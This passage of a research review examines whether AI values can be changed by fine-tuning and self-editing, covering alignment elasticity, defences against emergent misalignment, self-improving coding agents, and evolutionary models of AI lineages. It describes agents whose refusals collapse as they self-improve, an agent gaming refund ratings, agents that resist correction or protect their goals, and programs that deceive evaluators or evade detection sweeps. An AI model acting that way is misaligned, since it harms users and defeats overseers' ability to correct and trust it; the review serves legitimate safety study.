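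Measuring only a model's current opinions can miss the effects of this history. Some models leaned Democratic after three stages but had leaned Republican after the first. Further fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% in models that had leaned Democratic at both points. Among models that had gone through two stages, the gap was smaller, at 37% against 26%. Tests of a robust system can similarly miss variation that appears only after later changes.

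### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models are elastic, meaning they resist moving away from the behaviour they learned in pretraining and tend to return to it when trained further.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives a text probability *p* can encode it in about −log₂ *p* bits, so reducing the training loss is the same as shortening the code. A model of limited size can't encode everything perfectly, and it shortens the total most by fitting the largest dataset well. Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining (*D*₁), a much smaller one for alignment (*D*₂), and a still smaller set of new examples. As the new examples increase, the fit to the first two datasets worsens in inverse proportion to their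 size:

|*D*₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| × Δ₂

Here, Δ is the increase in the KL divergence between the model's output and the dataset, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

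This result depends on more than the difference in data volume. Suppose a model has unlimited capacity and no text appears in more than one dataset. Adding 1% more data then makes every old text about 1% less probable, which lengthens each text's code by the same 0.014 bits whether it came from pretraining or alignment. The disproportion therefore depends on the theorem's other assumptions, including that frequencies within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The theorem also describes a model that fits all the data at once, whereas developers fine-tune models in sequence, usually without the original pretraining data.

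Their experiments test resistance more directly. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained later versions on earlier answers, and earlier versions on later answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions used different texts, and the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict.

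To test rebound, researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more examples in the first stage started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off, and the fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

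These results are consistent with elasticity, but the second round of training directly targeted the opposite behaviour, so the models could have been learning from the new examples rather than returning to their pretrained behaviour. A better test would train on harmless data and measure whether the model moves closer to its pretrained version.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, did this for different kinds of training example. They ranked 15,000 harmless examples by gradient size, which is how strongly each example would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned copies of two chat models on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients or 3,000 chosen at random. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

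| Training examples | KL divergence from pretrained model | KL divergence from original chat model | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |

The original chat model's attack success rate was 2.1%. The Llama model showed the same pattern, so harmless data can move a model towards its pretrained behaviour, and some examples move it more than others. But many of the large-gradient examples were questions with very short answers, where a chat model would normally write at length. Part of the movement may therefore be a change in style.

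Evidence from the weights is weaker. In the final layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than medium ones did, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41, and the effect did not appear in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues describe this as preliminary support for elasticity.

### Repeated misalignment and realignment

If models tend to return to one kind of behaviour, training them towards it should be consistently easier than training them away from it. Rao and colleagues tested both directions by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. One series of runs went from risky to safe and back to risky advice, and another went from safe to risky and back to safe. They checked for emergent misalignment during training.

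At first, the results suggested that the model had a strong tendency towards good behaviour, and that realignment was quick and gave lasting protection. Training on risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, but training on only 40 safe examples removed most of the effect. The model then stayed aligned through a second round of training on risky advice.

The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparently instant realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model became misaligned again when they returned to risky advice. The model could go through this cycle repeatedly. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

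This result is evidence against a one-way pull in either direction, at least for this model. It also suggests that other findings of resistance should be checked by matching the datasets that train towards and away from a value for length and style. The resistance experiment with successive versions did not do this. But Rao and colleagues show the later cycles mainly as trends for one model family, so their results don't rule out a small difference in how much training each direction needs.

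### Keeping updates close to the alignment direction

A developer who wants to keep a model's values while teaching it something new can restrict how training changes the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define the alignment direction as the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its pretrained version. They moved models along this direction and along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one before it became unsafe, Qwen-2 44 times and Gemma-2 67 times. They call this long, thin safe region a narrow safety basin.

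Their method splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and penalises the second part:

loss = task loss + *λ* × (size of the part at right angles)²

In two dimensions, if the alignment direction is (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the penalty is 16*λ*. The model can still learn in the penalised directions if this reduces the task loss enough.

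The researchers fine-tuned four chat models to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The share of unsafe answers to malicious requests averaged 43.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.6% with the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy on the news task only from 88.3% to 87.8%. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on school mathematics, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 56% to 14.4% and slightly raised accuracy. Values of *λ* between 0.1 and 10 worked well, but accuracy dropped at higher values.

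It's less clear that the method works because of the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates were almost exactly at right angles to it, but most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles in a space with billions of dimensions. The penalty would then apply to nearly all of a harmful update, much like a simple limit on how far the weights can move. Safety did not improve when they penalised only movement along the alignment direction, but we would expect the same result if the original penalty worked only by limiting distance. Comparing the method with a simple distance limit would settle whether the direction matters.

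### What other defences cost

Methods that keep a model close to its original state can also stop it from learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several defences for this effect in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples about code, law, medicine and security. A good defence would prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task in the data, harmful or not.

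One defence is a KL penalty. Another adds an "evil" persona vector to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights don't need to move in that direction to fit the data. The developer removes the vector after training. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but with an instruction to be malicious in place of the vector. A fourth defence mixes in harmless examples, selected because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does. These examples made up 5% of the data.

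To see whether the defences blocked unusual but harmless learning, the researchers also taught models arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. The table averages the misalignment results over the four harmful datasets and gives accuracy on the hardest version of the arithmetic task:

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Harmful answers on the trained subject | Arithmetic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
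| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

The KL penalty failed on arithmetic because it applied to the training examples, so it discouraged the answers the model was supposed to learn. Soligo and colleagues avoided this by applying their penalty only to other subjects. But the stricter penalty, which covered the training examples, did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Accuracy there was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

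Persona vectors had a different weakness in reinforcement learning. A smaller model trained on school mathematics improved from 66% to 91% without a defence, but fell to 38% with a strong persona vector. The model has to produce good answers before training can reward them, which may be difficult while the vector is disrupting its activity. Mixing in harmless examples did not reduce the gain, although the researchers chose them at random in this test.

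The extra examples therefore offered the best balance, but most scores in the table come from single runs. The selected examples also left the model incoherent more often than the KL penalty or persona vector did, though less often than training with no defence.

Some defences are also less effective against gradual loss of safety than against emergent misalignment. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmless tasks in succession and averaged its attack success rate over the stages. The average was 36.7% with ordinary training, 33.5% with a KL penalty and 10.2% when they used only examples with medium gradients. This selection did not reduce average task performance on this model, but it required 51% more computation. Choosing examples mattered more than limiting the size of each update, which hardly helped.

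### Where models resist and where they move easily

The clearest resistance comes from training methods that tie a model to its starting point. PPO hardly changed opinions even when the training data strongly favored one side, and DPO changed them only partly when the starting model rarely gave the desired answer. A developer can weaken this resistance by reducing the penalty for departing from the starting model, changing the data or using supervised fine-tuning instead. Because the resistance is partly a design choice, it is weak evidence about whether the values themselves are hard to change.

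Supervised fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that training can easily move a model's values in either direction. Fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning models back to an even split, and fine-tuning also made one model misaligned, realigned it, and made it misaligned again. Elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour, can make some changes easier than others. Harmless training can move a model towards its pretrained behaviour, and models whose opinions have changed can be easier to change back. But the strength of this tendency depends on the training examples, and nobody has shown that it prevents a developer from giving a model a chosen value.

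There is also little sign that viability limited these changes. Bhatia and colleagues found no loss of performance on standard tests during supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that performance on eight general tests did not vary systematically with the mixture of opinions in the data. Models with opposite political leanings could be about equally capable, and ordinary training could move a model from one leaning towards the other. This evidence covers only stated opinions on survey questions, which a model may be able to change without altering much else. An aim that guides how a model plans or uses its abilities could be harder to change without damaging performance.

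## Agents that edit themselves and must keep working

An agent that rewrites its own code has to keep working throughout, unlike a model being fine-tuned, because one bad edit can leave it unable to make another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests on programming tasks. Each agent is code that runs a language model. The agent can rewrite all of this code, including its instructions, tools and working procedure, but the language model's weights stay fixed.

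The system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with a single simple one. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes the loop in detail:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share *s* of its tasks and has *c* children gets the weight σ(10(*s* − 0.5))/(1 + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). With no children, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth.
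2. It usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate language model reads the log of the failure and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

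The last step is an explicit but lenient viability test, since a child doesn't have to be better than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. Its ancestors include two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have ended this lineage.

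Agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They therefore explore a viable region whose boundary the researchers have fixed.

### Whether the edits hit their target

Biologists usually treat mutations as undirected, meaning that an organism's need for a mutation doesn't make it more likely to occur. A self-editing agent reads about its failures before it changes anything, so we might expect its edits to be directed. One test of this used the system's public logs.

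The test relies on step 2 choosing the failed task at random. If reading about a failure helps the agent to repair it, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 10 points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

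The diagnoses may still have been useful, because the system requests general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure would show no extra benefit for the chosen failure. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal: let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. This resembles the "arrival of the frequent" in biology, in that ideas the language model produces readily appear early, whatever the failure.

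Self-edits can be directed under other conditions. In a separate experiment, He had a small language model revise its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. With the new instructions, the model solved that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other failed questions. But its total score fell by 19 points on average, because it now failed 31% of the questions it had previously got right. We therefore shouldn't assume that all agents' self-edits lack direction because those in the logs did, especially since the logged system used models much weaker than today's.

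### How undirected edits can raise a score

If the edits had no particular target, something else must explain the rise from 20% to 50%. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average gain was only 1.1 points, but the gains from individual edits varied widely.

He simulated the run with edits whose true effects averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The simulation kept the measured share of working children and the system's rules for choosing parents. Across 2,000 simulated runs, the median best score was 51%, almost exactly the real result. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one edit in six gains at least 6.4 points, and five such edits in one lineage are enough to produce the whole rise. He took the spread of effects from the same run, so the match shows only that selection among undirected edits could have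 produced the rise.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, in which every working child replaced its parent whether or not it was better. This is close to the lone learner of earlier sections, which keeps anything that still runs. Requiring only viability kept the agent working but did little to improve it, and the best score in 80 attempts was 23.3%.

Evolutionary models fit this system better than they fit ordinary training, because the edits show no sign of being directed at the failures that prompt them, children inherit most of their parents' advantage, and the system tests viability explicitly. Some results about large populations still don't apply. The archive holds at most a few dozen agents and never removes one, so nothing pushes the agents towards robust states as competition does in a large population of viruses.

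Neither study measured values. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they selected and tested agents for coding ability. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

### How often an edit leaves a working agent

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with one in which the original agent edits every descendant. The self-editing version reached higher scores, which they attribute to agents becoming better at improving themselves. He finds no sign that better agents made more valuable edits. What differed was how often an edit left a working agent:

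| Benchmark | Agent edits itself | Original agent edits its descendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 49% | 33% |
| Polyglot, with tasks in several programming languages | 75% | 23% |

When agents edited themselves, the share on SWE-bench rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. With the fixed editor, it fell from 42% to 23%.

He compares this to the evolution of mutational robustness, but biologists measure robustness against a given set of mutations, whereas an agent that edits itself changes both the code and the editor. The higher share could therefore arise because the code tolerates edits better, because the editor makes fewer mistakes, or because each editor is best at editing its own code. Researchers could separate these explanations by having several editors work on the same set of agents. They would also need more runs, because each figure in the table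 comes from a single run.

Which explanation is right matters for value drift. If the code has become more tolerant, careless changes to the agent's aims are also more likely to survive, whereas if the editor has become more careful, it may avoid such changes altogether.

### Agents that keep working while their safety declines

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: its language model, memory, tools and workflow.

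The workflow experiment is the closest to a viability test that ignores safety. An automatic search revised an agent's working procedure 20 times, and the researchers kept the version that did best on a set of programming problems. They then asked the agent to write harmful software. The original version refused 36.3% of these requests and the final one only 5.6%, while the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and picked one. It tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation.

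Memory had an even larger effect on refusals. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. When Shao and colleagues added these notes to harmful requests, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though its weights hadn't changed. Some of the fall in refusals may have come from filling the prompt with coding advice. The researchers could check this by substituting notes of the same length from another source.

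In the tool experiments, agents built a tool for a harmless task and were then given a similar task with a hidden security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack files and later use it on a file designed to overwrite part of the system. Averaged over eight language models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. There is no earlier rate to compare this to, so it isn't evidence that the agents became less safe.

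Language models that trained themselves on tasks of their own making became less safe in every case that Shao and colleagues tested. In the two models they tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. A customer-service agent with a growing memory changed much more suddenly. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. An observer could have extrapolated the gradual decline, but could not have predicted from the first 50 rounds when the agent would change.

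These experiments answer part of the question about which values are reachable. A refusal rate reflects a disposition, though a narrow one, and one viable path to a disposition is enough to prove that it is reachable. The refusal rate fell by nearly half within three rounds in one case and by more than four fifths within 20 revisions in another, and the revised workflow did its job better than any other in its series. The need to keep working therefore doesn't protect an agent's safety unless the test for whether the agent works also measures safety.

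Simple fixes only partly reversed the changes. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety warning to the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Deleting the notes would presumably restore the original behaviour completely, since nothing else had changed, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

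### Stricter tests

A developer could respond by adopting only edits that pass a harder test. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out what such a test can guarantee. Suppose an agent fails a share *Z* of its tasks. An edit adds *L* to its overall expected score through the tasks it used to fail, and changes its scores on the tasks it used to pass by at most *δ* on average. Then

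change in overall score ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*δ*

If the agent fails 20% of its tasks and *δ* is 0.05, the agent could lose up to 0.04 on the old successes after the edit. The developer should adopt the edit only if *L* exceeds 0.04 plus a margin for measurement error.

Once the agent is close to a perfect score, no edit can pass this test, even though better versions may exist. The agent has too few failures left to fix for *L* to exceed the allowance for losses. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which one successful edit clearly improves the agent but leaves it unable to generate any further edit that qualifies.

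The limit on *δ* could also restrain value drift. It caps changes in either direction on tasks that the agent already handles well, so a developer who included tests of values among those tasks would reject edits that shifted the results too far. But the cap applies to each edit separately, so small shifts could still add up unless the developer also compared each version with the original.

### Whether the agent can still learn from correction

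Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that self-edits chosen for their usefulness can make an agent harder to correct, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. An agent might learn from both its success at tasks and corrections from people. If corrections sometimes lower its task score, an edit that gives them less weight will look like an improvement. After enough such edits, the agent still works, improves and receives corrections, but they hardly change it, even if it isn't hostile to its overseers.

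In this report's terms, the argument is that selection for performance can make an agent less steerable without visibly changing its values. The agent could lose the concepts a correction depends on, give corrections less weight, or start rejecting edits that would make it easier to teach.

The evidence so far is slight. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data, either stopping at a fixed limit or continuing well past it. The two versions had almost the same accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the version that stopped and 0.44 in the one that continued. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the classifier did not edit itself, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

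A direct test would be easy to add to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Every few generations, researchers could give copies of the current agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much their behaviour changed on related cases. Wang and colleagues propose adopting an edit only if it preserves both the agent's usefulness and its responsiveness to correction. They point out that the agent must not be able to edit the test, or it will optimise the test too.

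### Approval by the agent itself

So far, only an external test could stop an edit. A more capable agent might also refuse edits it judges undesirable. An edit then has to leave the agent working and have the approval of the version that makes it, which can only shrink the set of reachable values.

Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse when an agent would approve a change of goal. A utility function gives every possible future a score. Let *u* be the agent's current utility function, and *h*(*u*) the future that results if its later versions pursue *u* as well as they can. For any alternative *u*′,

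*u*(*h*(*u*)) ≥ *u*(*h*(*u*′))

provided that the goal affects the future only through what the agent does. Suppose an agent wants stamps and expects to collect 100 if it goes on wanting them. If it came to want coins instead, it would collect 100 coins and perhaps ten stamps. The agent compares these futures by its current goal, so it counts stamps and declines the change. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already reached a similar conclusion.

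The result of self-modification depends on how the agent judges the future. If it judges each future moment only by the goal it will have at that moment, it gains by adopting a goal that is always satisfied. Everitt and colleagues warn that such agents may end up caring only about survival.

Their proof also assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do to it. A real agent could unknowingly approve an edit that changes its values, as the coding agents in the misevolution experiments may have done when they wrote their notes. The new version would then judge further edits by its new values and might reject an attempt to restore the old ones.

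The three-setting learner shows the effect of such mistakes. When it made changes at random, it took eight attempts on average to reach *v* = 1. If it vetoes changes to *v* but overlooks one in a hundred, the average rises to about 450. Self-approval makes drift much slower, but the learner still spends half its time at each value in the long run, because it vetoes changes away from *v* = 1 just as reliably. An observer could forecast its value over the next hundred attempts more confidently, but an overseer who needed its consent would find an accidental change harder to reverse.

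### The evaluative lock

Revising one's own standards raises a more general problem. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's working rules, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criterion that decides which changes to keep. If the system replaces its criterion, some criterion has to justify the replacement. If the old one does, the revision is valid only by the old standard. If another one does, we need to know what it is and where its authority comes from. Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock.

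A criterion can still change despite the lock. The environment can alter a system's criterion without any decision, the system can commit to an experience that will change it in ways it can't foresee, or it can test a new criterion on a copy. But in each case, whoever judges the change has to use some standard that stays fixed during the judgment. Koch classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system that rewrites its own improvement code under criteria set from outside, and finds no uncontroversial example of an AI system revising the criterion itself.

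One of He's experiments includes a small-scale version of the problem. He inserted faulty rules into a model's instructions, including one to write all counts in words. When the model answered "five" but the marking scheme required "5", the model had to diagnose the failure and revise its instructions. None of the 12 revisions prompted by this kind of failure overcame the rule. In six, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly. When He explicitly allowed the model to change rules about format, only one of 11 revisions fixed the problem.

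This was a rule about format in a model with 4 billion weights, and a better model would probably have noticed the mistake. Still, the model judged its failure by the faulty rule, so it took evidence against the rule as a reason to apply it more strictly. If an agent judges its failures by its values in the same way, feedback meant to correct those values could entrench them.

### Agents that revise their stated values

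*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, November 2026) reports an experiment in which agents could rewrite a statement of their own values. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Some agents began each session by reading an instruction file that contained a short statement of one of four values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement or self-transcendence. Others read an irrelevant text of similar length or a sentence telling them that they had no values.

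In the main experiment, the statements stayed fixed but affected what the agents built. One task from the ALE-Bench collection was to write a program that draws a polygon under constraints. All ten agents told to prefer bold changes ended up with flexible methods that search the space cell by cell or divide it into regions. All ten told to prefer proven approaches kept a simpler method based on columns. Both groups produced working programs, so requiring a working program did not favour either of the opposing statements, although the bold agents scored higher.

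Liang and colleagues then repeated this task with agents that could revise their value statements in every session. The rules about safety and honest scoring stayed fixed. The average final scores were:

| Starting statement | Fixed | Open to revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
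| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,400 to 20,400. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were individually statistically significant, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. Some narrowing would also occur by chance, because the most extreme groups in one experiment tend to be less extreme in the next.

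Liang and colleagues measured the agents' scores, which doesn't establish that their values converged. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised value statements had become highly specific to the task and several times longer. If an agent fills its value statement with advice about polygons, its original values may have less influence on what it does. Alternatively, agents could keep different values and learn enough about the task to perform equally well. Either possibility would narrow the spread of scores without bringing the agents' values closer together.

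Giving the revised statements to new agents on an unrelated task would help distinguish these explanations. If the values had converged, agents whose statements began with openness or conservation should make similar choices. If the old differences reappeared, the original values had persisted alongside the technical advice. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised statements transfer to other tasks.

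The revisions don't contradict the theorem that an agent will protect its current goal, because a paragraph in an instruction file is not a utility function. The agents also had dispositions from their training and a task with a score to improve. They could have treated the paragraph as a means of raising that score and rewritten it whenever a different text seemed more useful. To test whether agents protect their values, researchers would have to let them edit whatever governs their choices, which for these agents is probably mostly in the weights.

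## Whether persistence selects for particular values

The self-editing agents in those experiments went through at most 80 rounds of editing. Over thousands of versions, selection could favor particular values as well as remove agents that stop working. If agents with a certain value leave more successors than agents without it, that value may spread even though both kinds work.

### Selection and redesign

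The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates two ways in which a value can become more or less common. Let *z* be 1 for an agent that has the value and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of *z* is the share of agents with the value. Let *f* be an agent's fitness, here the number of successors it leaves, and ⟨*f*⟩ the average fitness. Then from one generation to the next

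change in share = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

where *z*′ is the share of an agent's successors that have the value, and the average on the right gives more weight to agents with more successors. The first term is selection. It is positive if agents with the value leave more successors than the others. The second term is redesign, meaning any tendency of successors to differ from their parents.

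Suppose half of all agents have a value and leave 1.2 successors each on average, while the others leave one. Selection alone would raise the share of agents with the value from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. But if one in ten successors of agents with the value lacks it, and no other agents gain it, the share falls to 49.1% and eventually settles at 40%. If one in five lacks it, the value dies out, although selection favours it in every generation.

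### A tree of programs

In living things, redesign consists of mutations, which are mostly small and roughly reversible. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, where a single generation can change almost everything. The possible programs form a tree. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. If *m* is the parent of *n*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

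*y*ₙ = *Q*ₙₘ × *f*ₘ × *y*ₘ

where *y*ₘ is the amount of program *m* now running, *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that *m* designs *n*, and *f*ₘ is the fitness of *m*, which here means the computing resources that humans give its successors. Humans choose *f*, but nobody controls *Q*, because a program designs whatever its code leads it to design.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose the tree has a single branch, so that each program can design only one successor, and the fitness of successive programs is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each program in turn makes up the whole population, so humans have no better program to favour. A capable AI might design worse successors because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards later success.

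The fitness of a program today is therefore a poor guide to how its line will do. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. If one unit of program *n* has *Z*ₙ(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞

This exponent is the geometric mean of the line's growth factor per generation. A line whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2. A line with a steady fitness of 2.1 grows about 130 times as much over 100 generations, although the arithmetic mean of 1 and 4 is higher, at 2.5.

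Redesign can preserve or lower a program's lineage exponent but can't raise it, because all the new program's descendants are also descendants of the original. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the first program will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, even if it is very common for a while. Forecasts of future values based on the number of copies now running could therefore be badly wrong.

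### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that fitness converges to its highest reachable level under two further conditions. Reachable fitness must have an upper limit, *f**, and every program must have at least a fixed chance *η* of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

Suppose *f** is 2 and *η* is 5%. Locked copies of the fittest program double every generation. Unlocked programs lose at least 5% of their successors to locked copies, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of 1.9 at most. Over 100 generations, the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs grows at least about 170-fold. Eventually nearly the whole population consists of programs that no longer redesign themselves. Drift within each of their lines has stopped, though a fitter line can still replace a less fit one.

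A weaker condition gives a much weaker guarantee. If each program merely has a 5% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever, and its long-run geometric mean is only guaranteed to be at least *η* × *f**, or 0.1 in this example. If fitness has no upper limit, a large part of the population may repeatedly have very low fitness, even with locking.

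The theorem is about fitness, and values are not part of it. Two programs with different values and the same maximal fitness can both persist indefinitely. Persistence favours a particular value in this model only if the value affects how many resources a program's successors receive.

### Deception that pays

Deception can affect those resources when people decide which programs to continue. Harris splits each program into its capability and its strategy for deceiving human evaluators, and assumes that the two contribute separately to fitness:

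*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D

With locking and a limit on fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, only a maximally capable and maximally deceptive program reaches the total of 12. If locked copies of that program start out as common as locked copies of an equally capable honest program, they are about 95 times as common after 25 generations.

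Harris makes the strong assumptions that any level of capability can go with any strategy for deception, and that deceptive and honest programs are equally good at designing capable successors. Harris also leaves out communication between programs, merging of their code, and evaluators who learn from experience.

If evaluators caught and penalised some deception, *f*_D would be negative for clumsy strategies. The same proof then implies that selection favours whichever strategy gains the most fitness. That strategy is undetected deception unless evaluators catch every deception that would otherwise beat honesty. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward fooling people.

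### The case for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will produce selfish AI systems. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, the argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit the difference. Hendrycks expects AI systems in a competitive market to meet all these conditions. Altruism evolves mainly where it helps relatives or where others return the favour, and Hendrycks thinks neither mechanism is likely to protect humans from AI systems that surpass them in every way.

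In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in the journal PNAS. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators.

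Tierra, an early simulation of self-copying computer programs, supports this. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure in Tierra was for rapid copying. The programs became shorter and shorter, which saved copying time. Some began to run other programs' copying code, a form of parasitism that nobody had designed or rewarded.

Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains the PNAS paper's other main argument in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*: any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help an organism escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in 10,000 self-copying agents is good at evading detection. Each time defenders sweep the network, they delete 99% of ordinary agents and 50% of evasive ones, and the survivors multiply before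 the next sweep. Evasive agents make up 0.5% of the population after the first sweep, 20% after the second and 93% after the third.

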